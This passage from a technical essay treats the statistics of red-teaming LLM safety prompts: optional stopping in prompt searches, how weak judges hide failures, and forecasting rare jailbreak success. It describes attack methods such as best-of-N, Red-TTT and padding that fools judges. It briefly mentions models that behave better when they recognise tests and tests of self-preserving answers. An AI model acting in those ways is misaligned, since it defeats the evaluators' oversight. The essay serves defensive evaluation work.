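| The judge is accurate. | A prompt whose failures the judge misses scores as well as a safe one. |

The second and third problems do the most obvious damage. Suppose the proposer is useless and every candidate prompt fails 1% of the time. The loop tests each candidate with 200 fresh attacks and stops at the first batch with no failures. Each batch has a 13.4% chance of having none, so the loop stops after about 7.5 rounds on average. By then it has run about 1,500 tests and seen about 15 failures, still a 1% rate. If the deployer reports only the last batch, the search seems to have found a better prompt.

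In this example, the bound from the last batch happens to be true, since 200 clean tests give a bound of 1.5% and the real failure rate is 1%. Suppose instead that every candidate fails 2% of the time. A batch is then clean with probability 1.8%, so the loop takes about 57 rounds on average, but it still stops eventually. When it does, the deployer announces a failure rate below 1.5%, which is always wrong. If the deployer had tested a single batch fixed in advance, they would have made this mistake only 1.8% of the time.

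Statistical warnings about checking results for significance before deciding whether to collect more data date to the 1940s, when the mathematician William Feller noticed the practice in research on extra-sensory perception (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*). Another statistician later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Researchers can do this without bad faith. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to it.

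### Fresh tests and a correction for many candidates

The simplest repair is to run the search without restrictions, freeze the winning prompt, and then test the prompt on a newly drawn set of attacks that played no part in the search. The bound from this final test holds regardless of how the search was run. If the prompt has no failures on 299 new attacks, the deployer has 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

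However, a good prompt can easily fail a test this strict. A prompt with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes all 299 tests only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% only 74% of the time. A deployer can plan for this by choosing a larger test in advance. A test of 473 attacks that allows at most one successful attack also supports the 1% bound. But the deployer can't edit the prompt after a failure and repeat the 299 tests as if for the first time, because that would be the same search loop with larger batches.

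Alternatively, the deployer can pay for the repeated attempts in advance. Suppose there are K candidates and the deployer will accept any that passes cleanly. The probability that at least one candidate with a failure rate of p or more gets through is at most K(1 − p)^n. To keep this below 5%, the deployer needs

n ≥ ln(0.05/K) / ln(1 − p).

For K = 100 and p = 1%, n is 757 instead of 299. Each tenfold increase in K adds only about 229 tests per candidate. If the deployer writes down all the candidates before drawing the attacks, the same 757 attacks can be used to test all of them. But if the proposer learns from each round's failures, each new candidate needs a fresh set.

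The deployer often doesn't know K at the start. The permitted 5% error can then be divided among an unlimited number of rounds, for instance by giving round k a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of it, since these fractions add up to one. The first round then needs 368 tests without a failure for the 1% bound, the seventh 699 and the hundredth 1,216. This takes many more tests than freezing one prompt, so the correction makes most sense for a deployer who expects the final test to fail several times.

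### Tests that stay valid whenever they stop

A third repair lets the deployer check the results after every test and stop at any time. Statisticians call this anytime-valid inference, and Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a betting game. A sceptic bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% or more, starting with one unit of money and reinvesting all of it each time. The sceptic may place only bets that would not make money on average if the hypothesis were true. Ville's inequality (1939) then implies that, if the hypothesis is true, the sceptic's money has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. If the money reaches 20, the deployer can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, whatever their reason for stopping.

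A simple way to bet is to choose a rival failure rate, say 0.1%, and multiply the sceptic's money after each test by the probability of the result at that rate divided by its probability at 1%. A clean test multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. With no failures, the money reaches 20 after 332 tests. One failure takes about 254 clean tests to make up, which raises the total to 587, compared with 473 when the number of tests is fixed in advance and one failure is permitted. If the true rate is 0.1%, the money reaches 20 after about 445 tests on average.

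The rule of three corresponds to a sceptic betting everything on a failure rate of zero, against a rate of 1%. Starting with one unit, the sceptic multiplies their money by 1/0.99 after each clean test and reaches 20 at test 299, but a single failure leaves them with nothing. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it, because no amount of later evidence can restore the money. Checking the results after each test does not invalidate the bound, so a deployer who will give up the claim at the first failure can stop early and state the bound for the number of tests completed. The search loop is invalid because the sceptic starts again with new money after each loss. If the sceptic had to divide one unit among 100 candidates, each share would have to grow from 0.01 to 20, which takes 757 clean tests, as in the correction for K.

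Some anytime-valid methods are poorly suited to rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an interval for failure rates of any size, with a half-width of √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of tests and δ is the permitted error. With no failures and δ = 5%, it takes about 32,000 tests to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%. Unlike the betting test, the formula does not take advantage of the low variance of rare events. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) points to methods that remain valid when a deployer compares several prompts, shifts tests towards the promising ones, and stops early.

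Some statisticians would solve the problem with Bayesian inference, in which the conclusion depends on the data and the prior but not on the reason for stopping. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this principle to shorten evaluations of language models, but warns that it may fail if the evaluator selects test items adaptively or the model changes during testing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, adds that Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, resist optional stopping only under certain conditions. In a search loop, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior for the last candidate. If 56 similar prompts have just failed, it is hard to justify giving the 57th a prior that ignores those failures.

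### How far a clean run should move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean run favours one belief about a model over another. The comparison is between an elevated failure rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n,

and the odds that the rate is elevated are multiplied by Λ₀. After 520 clean tests, Λ₀ is 0.07 if the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, so the odds fall by a factor of almost 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77 and the odds hardly change.

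This is a stricter standard than the upper bound. After 299 clean tests, a deployer can rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, but Λ₀ for 1% against 0.5% is 0.22. Someone who started with even odds between the two rates should still think there is an 18% chance that the rate is 1%. Kaur sets the required ratio at τ = 1/(L × O₀), where deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay and O₀ is the initial odds of an elevated rate. With L = 100 and even odds, a clean run must reduce the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 tests when p_u is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

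Turning the formula around gives a threshold harm rate. With a budget of N_max independent tests, and with r as the ratio of the acceptable rate to the elevated one, a clean run can provide the required evidence only if the elevated rate is above roughly

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N_max × (1 − r)).

With 100,000 tests and r = 0.5, the threshold is 1.4 in 100,000 if the deployer wants the odds to halve, and 4.6 in 100,000 if the deployer wants them to fall tenfold. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a budget, and argues that for rarer harms developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. But the limit of 100,000 tests is an assumption about cost, and automated tests are cheap. Collecting 100,000 independent attacks may be harder than paying for the tests.

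Kaur also tabulates how often a model with a given failure rate would produce a clean run, under the name "false certification".

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

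The numbers are correct, but the name is easy to misread. They give the chance that a bad prompt passes, while a deployer wants to know the chance that a prompt that passed is bad. That chance depends on how common bad prompts are. Suppose every candidate has a failure rate of either 1% or 0.1%. If one in ten has the 1% rate, a prompt that passes 520 tests without a failure has a 0.1% chance of being one of them. If nine in ten do, the chance is 7.5%.

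### Which of Kaur's claims hold up

Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks have gone too far, and the main evidence is a comparison between a clean run and a single failure. For 520 tests, the clean run is the stronger evidence whenever the elevated failure rate is above about 0.13%. At 1%, it provides 3.8 bits of evidence and one failure provides 2.8, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. But at that rate, both results are evidence that the model is safer, because a model that fails 1% of the time would produce about five failures in 520 tests. Kaur mentions this in passing. The clean run outweighs opposing evidence from a single failure only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A reproducible failure also proves that the prompt can fail, which no clean run can rule out.

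The claim that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms is better supported. AdvBench has enough prompts that a run with no failures can bound the failure rate at 1%, and can shift the odds tenfold toward a rate of 0.5% over 1%. Kaur also claims that current benchmarks support a hundredfold shift at 1%, but this relies on a benchmark of 2,100 items. The benchmark of that size is SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge that doesn't try to elicit harmful output. AdvBench and HarmBench are too small for a hundredfold shift, and far too small to compare two models. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 0.5% with 80% reliability takes about 3,700 tests of each model, so when failures are this rare, a search loop that ranks candidate prompts on a few hundred attacks is mostly ranking noise.

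A test that finds no failures also gives no information about attacks from a different source unless something links the two sources. Kaur proves this by showing that all the failures could lie in a region that the test almost never reaches but users reach constantly. Kaur also found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Kaur concedes that those queries represent ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still be close to what real attackers send.

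Kaur also acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the examples use assumed failure rates because few have been published for leading models. Kaur adds that the result on rare harms could fail if adaptive attackers find rare failures more efficiently than random tests do. This limit matters a great deal for safety prompts, because the usual threat is an adaptive attacker. Kaur does not address optional stopping or selection among prompts, so the likelihood ratio applies to a frozen prompt and fresh tests.

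### Tests that are not independent

Benchmark writers often produce prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a template will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per cluster (here, prompts per template) and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones.

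Kaur rightly warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. For 500 tests from 20 templates with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6% if the tests are independent. With ρ = 0.1, the bound is 2.0% if the effective size is put into the exact formula and 1.2% under the beta-binomial model. If all prompts from one template always gave the same result, the 500 tests would be equivalent to only 20 independent ones, and the bound would be 13.9%.

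In a reporting template, Kaur asks evaluators to estimate ρ from the run or give an upper bound, but a run with no failures provides no information about how failures cluster. The estimate has to come from other data, such as results from the same attacks on the model without its safety prompt. *Depth, Not Breadth* suggests that clustering can be strong. It found that success rates for one attack split into two groups, with some harmful requests succeeding on nearly every attempt and many others succeeding rarely.

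Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The card therefore gives no failure rate per response, which is the rate a user would experience.

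### Campaigns and positive controls

Dependence between probes is strongest in an adaptive attack. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. If the campaign finds no failures, counting each probe as a trial would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. Counting the campaign as one trial gives a bound of 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

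Even a respectable adaptive test that finds no failures gives a loose bound on the attack success rate. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran an adaptive search against a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The search succeeded on none of 30 targets. If the targets were a random sample and the searches were independent, the success rate of such a search would be below 9.5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at the same confidence would take 299 searches with no successes.

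A campaign can nevertheless be worth far more than a benchmark prompt. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. One clean campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, this is one ninth, or 3.17 bits, which would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. If q₀ is 0.85, one clean campaign gives only 0.58 bits, because the attacker beats nearly everything and an occasional defeat means little. (A caption in Kaur's paper puts the difference between two such cases at two orders of magnitude, but the figures beside it are 3.17 bits for one campaign and 2.92 for five. Campaign for campaign, the ratio is about 5.4.)

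These probabilities are illustrative, and a deployer has to measure the real ones. Measuring q₁ requires testing the attacker on a positive control, a system known to be unsafe. For a safety prompt, the obvious control is the same model without the prompt, or with a prompt that attackers have already broken. If the attacker can't break the control either, its failure against the new prompt is no evidence of safety.

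The control needs a reasonable number of campaigns. An attacker that wins 9 out of 10 has an estimated q₁ of 0.9, but the true value could be as low as 0.61 at 95% confidence. If it were 0.61 and q₀ were still 0.1, a clean campaign would provide 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.2. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would weaken the evidence further. Kaur considers q₀ harder to measure than q₁, since it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. A cautious calculation needs only an upper limit on q₀.

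### Failures the judge misses

Medical reviewers face the same difficulty when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection was as well as how many patients took part. For a safety prompt, detection depends on the judge. A clean run bounds only the rate of failures that the judge would catch, so to bound the rate of all failures, the deployer has to divide by the share that the judge catches, as in the earlier example of 500 attempts. False alarms matter less because the deployer can read the flagged responses and dismiss them, whereas nobody normally reads the responses that the judge has passed.

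In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured how often four widely used judges missed harmful responses. They also had a model rewrite the responses as stories, which left the human verdicts unchanged, and in another test they added harmless text before and after each response. The table gives the share of harmful responses each judge missed, followed by the upper bound that 520 tests would support if that judge found no failures.

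| Judge | Original responses | Rewritten as stories | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% (0.60%) | 2% (0.59%) | 28% (0.80%) |
| WildGuard | 2% (0.59%) | 12% (0.65%) | 100% (no bound) |
| HarmBench | 12% (0.65%) | 36% (0.90%) | 12% (0.65%) |
| ShieldGemma | 50% (1.15%) | 70% (1.91%) | 90% (5.74%) |

WildGuard was the best judge on the original responses but useless when they had harmless text around them. This matters for prompt searches because a safety prompt can change the style of the model's answers. The judge might count a prompt as a success if it made the model wrap harmful help in polite disclaimers. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 50 harmful responses. WildGuard's 2% is one miss, and the true rate could be as high as 9%.

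*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did little better than chance at identifying harmful responses to adversarial attacks when half of the responses were harmful. This is worrying but only partly relevant to tests that find no failures. The researchers gathered 6,642 human labels, all on responses that a first judge had flagged as harmful, because checking the rest would have cost too much. People agreed with the flag in only 22% of cases. The study therefore documents false alarms well but excludes the failures that the first judge missed.

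A deployer can measure how often the judge misses failures by planting known failures among the test transcripts as a positive control. Suppose the judge catches all 100 planted failures, and the 520 real tests are clean. With 95% joint confidence (97.5% for each bound), the judge's miss rate is below 3.6% and the failure rate is below 0.73%. The planted failures should resemble those the safety prompt would let through, but nobody can fully check this while the prompt has no known failures.

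When there are too many flagged responses to read, a deployer can correct statistically for the judge's misses and false alarms. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate from a small set of human labels. They then use a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues to calculate the share of responses the judge would flag, on average, at a tolerated failure rate α, and lower the result to allow for errors in the estimates. A system passes if the judge flags a smaller share than this. The method is less suited to rare failures. With a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and α = 1%, the judge would flag 5.85% of responses from a prompt that fails 1% of the time and 5% from one that never fails. Estimating the false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell these apart takes at least 1,700 human labels, whereas reading 299 responses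 and finding no failures would establish the same 1% bound.

Adding a second judge can cause more failures to be missed. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, recommend a cascade in which an attack counts as successful only if two different judges agree. In their example, this raises the share of reported jailbreaks that are genuine from 14% to 57%, but it lowers the share of real jailbreaks caught from 90% to 76.5%, because a miss by either judge is enough to lose one. When the aim is to check a result of no failures, it is better to count a failure if either judge reports one, and then read the flagged cases. This catches 98.5% of failures if the judges err independently, but that is doubtful, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

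Noumi and colleagues also found that testing tools often record an attempt as a failed attack when the judge could not score it, for example because a provider blocked the response or the call ended in an error. They expect this to happen more often when an attack is working, which would make the system look safer than it is. If 10 of 520 attempts have no verdict, the run can't be counted as having no successful attacks. If all ten succeeded, the upper bound would be about 3.2% instead of 0.57%.

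## Estimating failures that testing has not found

A test run with no successful attacks puts an upper limit on the success rate of attacks from the tested source. A deployer may also want to know what a longer run would find, and two methods can extrapolate from the attempts already made. Species estimators use the number of kinds of attack seen only once to estimate how much of the attacker's repertoire has not yet appeared. Forecasts of repeated attempts project small success probabilities over thousands of tries.

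### Attack types as species

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the deployer sorts them into types, and 12 types appear exactly once. A randomly chosen attempt then has a 1.2% chance of being a type that doesn't appear among the other 999. The next attempt should reveal a new type with about the same probability.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types seen once (singletons) and n the number of attempts. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states the identity behind it. Let p_y be the probability that an attempt belongs to type y. The next attempt is the first of type y if n attempts miss that type and the next one hits it, so the total probability of a new type is

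M = Σ p_y (1 − p_y)^n.

Type y appears exactly once in n + 1 attempts with probability (n + 1) p_y (1 − p_y)^n, because any of the n + 1 attempts could be the one. Summing over all types gives the expected number of singletons, (n + 1)M. Dividing by n + 1 gives exactly M, however many types there are and however common each one is. Using n attempts instead of n + 1 makes almost no difference when n is 1,000.

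The estimate is right on average but can be wrong in a single run. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound that holds for any distribution of types. The probability that the true unseen share exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). For 1,000 attempts and a 5% risk of error, ε is 5.5 percentage points, much larger than the 1.2% estimate. Reducing ε to one point takes about 30,000 attempts, and the bound still doesn't account for the error in f₁.

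Ecologists also project how quickly new species will stop appearing. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the formulas for software. If f₂ types appeared exactly twice, the number of types still unseen is about f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂). After m more attempts, the chance of a new type falls to

(f₁/n) × [n f₀ / (n f₀ + f₁)]^(m + 1).

With 12 failure types seen once and 6 seen twice, about 12 types remain unseen. Another 1,000 attempts should reveal seven or eight of them and lower the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type to 0.44%. Making about 2,500 more attempts instead of 1,000 would lower that chance to 0.1%, so a tester can set a target and estimate how many attempts it will take to reach it.

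### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Fuzzing tests a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating these inputs as animals in a survey and the program's behaviours as their species. A behaviour might be a branch of code that the input runs, which gives testers plenty to observe even when the program never crashes.

Böhme counts a crash as a species of its own, because an input that runs only familiar branches could still cause one. If a campaign has produced no crashes, any crash would be a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper bound on the chance of a crash. Böhme tried the estimates on six programs, with 8.2 months of combined running time, and found that they had reasonably low bias and high precision.

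The same reasoning applies to a safety prompt if every successful attack counts as a new type. If 1,000 attacks all fail and 12 types appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2%. But if the attacks are independent, the absence of any success in 1,000 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence. The Good–Turing bound is looser whenever more than three types have appeared once.

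The Good-Turing estimate is more useful when testing has found failures. Suppose 60 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, in 25 different ways, and 12 of those ways worked only once. The probability that the next attempt succeeds in a new way is then about 1.2% (12 of 1,000), which can't be calculated from the zero-failure bound. If the deployer edits the prompt to stop all 25 ways, the 1.2% still applies only if the edit creates no new weakness.

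### When the tester learns from results

Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations of it. The probabilities of the types therefore change as the fuzzer moves towards whatever it has just discovered. The probability of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign, so estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the risk. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this error adaptive bias. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the target might have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer. The 2018 results, which also came from an adaptive fuzzer, were more encouraging.

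Böhme and colleagues proposed two classes of corrected estimator. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested one estimator from each class on eight programs, running a learning fuzzer for 24 hours. One estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average. The other was too high by a factor of about 70, which Lee and Böhme's refinement reduced to about 33.

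Many jailbreak attacks, including PAIR, also adjust their attempts towards whatever seems to work, so a Good–Turing estimate based on the early attempts would probably be too low for the later ones.

The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high when one input belongs to many types. Lee and Böhme imagine a program in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used region and runs about a thousand new branches. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. They correct this by counting the inputs that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. A species count for jailbreaks would need the same correction, since one attack can combine role-play, translation and a cipher.

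Even a good estimate of the chance of seeing new behaviour can greatly overstate the chance of a new failure, because most new behaviour is harmless. On four programs with known bugs, the error of the plain Good–Turing estimate was between 124 and 3,557 times the actual chance of triggering a new bug. With the correction, the error was still 39 to 348 times that chance. New types of jailbreak probably also fail more often than they succeed, at least against a good prompt.

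### How the grouping changes the answer

No one appears to have published a species estimate for jailbreaks. The nearest work, *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), asked a language model one question about oil producers 15 times and estimated how many kinds of answer had yet to appear. Red-teaming studies usually describe what they found. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six metrics, including how many threat categories the attacks triggered and how far they differed from known ones, but doesn't estimate what remains undiscovered.

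One obstacle is that attacks have no natural unit like a branch of code. If the deployer groups the 1,000 attempts by exact wording, every attempt may be a singleton, and the estimate is 100%. Grouping them by method might give 12 singletons and 1.2%. Grouping them into broad families might leave no singletons at all, and the estimate would be zero. These figures answer different questions, and the zero certainly doesn't mean that the prompt is safe. (Lee and Böhme replace zero singletons with one to avoid such a result.)

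Grouping attacks automatically by similarity would mostly sort them by subject, judging by one comparison in *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured similarity with an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers. Attacks that shared both the harmful request and the strategy had an average similarity of 0.717. Changing the strategy lowered this only to 0.649, whereas changing the request lowered it to 0.347. A deployer who wants to find new methods would need clusters that ignore the request, and *CoFiBreak* removes that information before comparing attacks.

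Fuzzing researchers face a related problem when they estimate how much of a program all possible inputs could reach. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, point out that a reliable estimate should stay about the same whether the tester groups inputs into 15-minute or 60-minute blocks. They cite *Empirical Evaluation of Frequency Based Statistical Models for Estimating Killable Mutants* (2024), which found that estimates became unreliable when the sampling unit changed. Their own paper has no results yet. It proposes to test 12 estimators on 100 generated programs, where the right answer is known, and to vary the grouping on 32 real programs.

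Later work disagrees about whether the estimates are too low or too high. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), a second plan, reports that earlier evaluations found them systematically too low. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes existing estimators as inaccurate, unstable and often too high. These papers are about totals, which are harder to estimate than the chance that the next input is new, because a total has to include types too rare to matter in practice. Deployers therefore have reason to be especially wary of any claim about how many jailbreak types exist.

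### A small chance over many tries

Forecasting whether repeated attempts will succeed doesn't require a list of attack types. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A prompt that stops 99.9% of attempts is therefore weak protection against someone who can automate them.

The calculation assumes that p is the same for every request, but some requests are much easier to break than others. Suppose 100 harmful requests have an average success rate of 0.1% per try. If every request has that rate, 1,000 tries at each will break about 63. If one request has a rate of 10% and the other 99 can't be broken, the same effort will break just one. A forecast therefore needs the whole distribution of rates across requests, not just the average.

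Hughes and colleagues studied this growth in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), using an attack that tries many altered versions of a request until one works. According to the summary in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the share of benchmark requests that the attack breaks grows predictably with the number of attempts.

A mixture of easy and hard requests can produce a smooth curve of this kind. The easy requests break early, and later breaks come more slowly because the remaining requests are harder. In a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. If that factor is two and 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, 20% are unbroken after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

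Such a curve can't continue indefinitely on a fixed set of requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of best-of-N attacks in which each request has its own success rate and the slope of the curve can vary with the number of attempts. It also defines a dataset's resolution budget as 1 divided by the lowest success rate among its requests. If the hardest request breaks once in 10,000 tries, the budget is 10,000. After 30,000 tries, even that request has a 95% chance of having broken, and further tries on the dataset reveal nothing about harder requests.

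The model also allows for a judge that raises false alarms, whose effect grows with repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of responses, it will mark 63% of requests as broken after 1,000 tries each, even if no attack has worked. The deployer has to read the flagged responses before fitting any curve to the results.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

Jones and colleagues ask how dangerous the worst of 100,000 queries will be, given a few hundred or a thousand similar queries that have all failed to elicit a harmful response. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the harmful behaviour. The model may refuse two queries in testing even though one would succeed once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion.

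Measuring such small probabilities by sampling responses takes a lot of compute. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose a specific harmful sentence and computed the probability that the model would produce it, which takes a single pass through the model. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities, and it does not count the many other responses that would give the same help.

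The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under the assumption that the upper tail follows a form called the Gumbel distribution,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants to estimate. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

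Suppose a deployer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in a hundred has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in a thousand has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q is 13.8 at n = 100 and 9.2 at n = 1,000, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n. Extrapolating to n = 100,000 gives about 4.1, so the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will elicit a failure 1.7% of the time. Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have shown no failures.

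Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts for two Claude models and their corresponding base models. They compared the Gumbel fit with a simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. In the table, an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

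| What the forecast predicts | Gumbel fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response from up to 500,000 queries, forecast from 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but the errors were uneven. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The remaining forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, and the Gumbel fit was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

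The results were better in a smaller but more realistic test. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, and counted a response as a success if it contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. This test excluded substances for which a query had already succeeded at least half the time. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether a larger set would contain such a query.

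In another experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary applications, such as sales or medical assistants, to test whether any would make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. When no prompt in the test set had raised the probability of the bad answer above 0.5, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. The questions were synthetic, and none of the prompts was adversarial.

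The method fails if the most dangerous queries work differently from those in the test set. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that succeeds half the time. A test set of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing none of these, and a line fitted to the other queries cannot predict them. A deployment with 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of receiving at least one. The split success rates in *Depth, Not Breadth* give some reason for concern. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries it includes. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) has since used the same theory in software testing to estimate the risk that a longer run will reveal a larger difference in behaviour than any found so far.

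### What a different attacker would find

In both methods, the probabilities describe only the attacker who made the attempts. In the Good–Turing formula, p_y is the chance that this attacker produces type y. If the attacker never uses ciphers, p_y is zero for every cipher, so ciphers add nothing to M and never appear as singletons, however many attempts the attacker makes. An attacker who writes only English role-plays could eventually exhaust its variations and bring the estimate close to zero, even though a second attacker could break the prompt with its first cipher. Böhme's bound likewise applies only to the probability that *the fuzzer* will find a vulnerability.

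Attackers differ this much in practice. Song and colleagues trained an attacker with a reward for varying its strategies and tested it against three leading models. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest existing attacker. The existing attacker might have found some of the additional strategies with more attempts, but a species estimate based on its output covers only the strategies it could produce.

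Extreme-value forecasts also have to be fitted separately for each attacker. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet write attack queries, and used forecasts to decide which model would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. In one example, Sonnet's worst query was more dangerous and its results improved faster with additional queries, but Haiku was still the better choice because it could make ten times as many. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the model that won more often, and 79% of the time when the resulting probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100. The comparison required sample queries from both models, and a deployer has no such sample from an attacker who hasn't appeared yet.

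The attacker can also change during the attack. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker's method stays fixed and only the random choices vary. *Red-TTT* (2026) instead updates the attacking model's weights after each group of attempts, using scores for the target's replies. With 120 attempts per request, best-of-N broke 55.9% of requests on average and Red-TTT broke 72.4%. Red-TTT therefore broke more than a third of the requests that best-of-N had not broken, and even a perfect forecast for best-of-N would not have predicted these failures.

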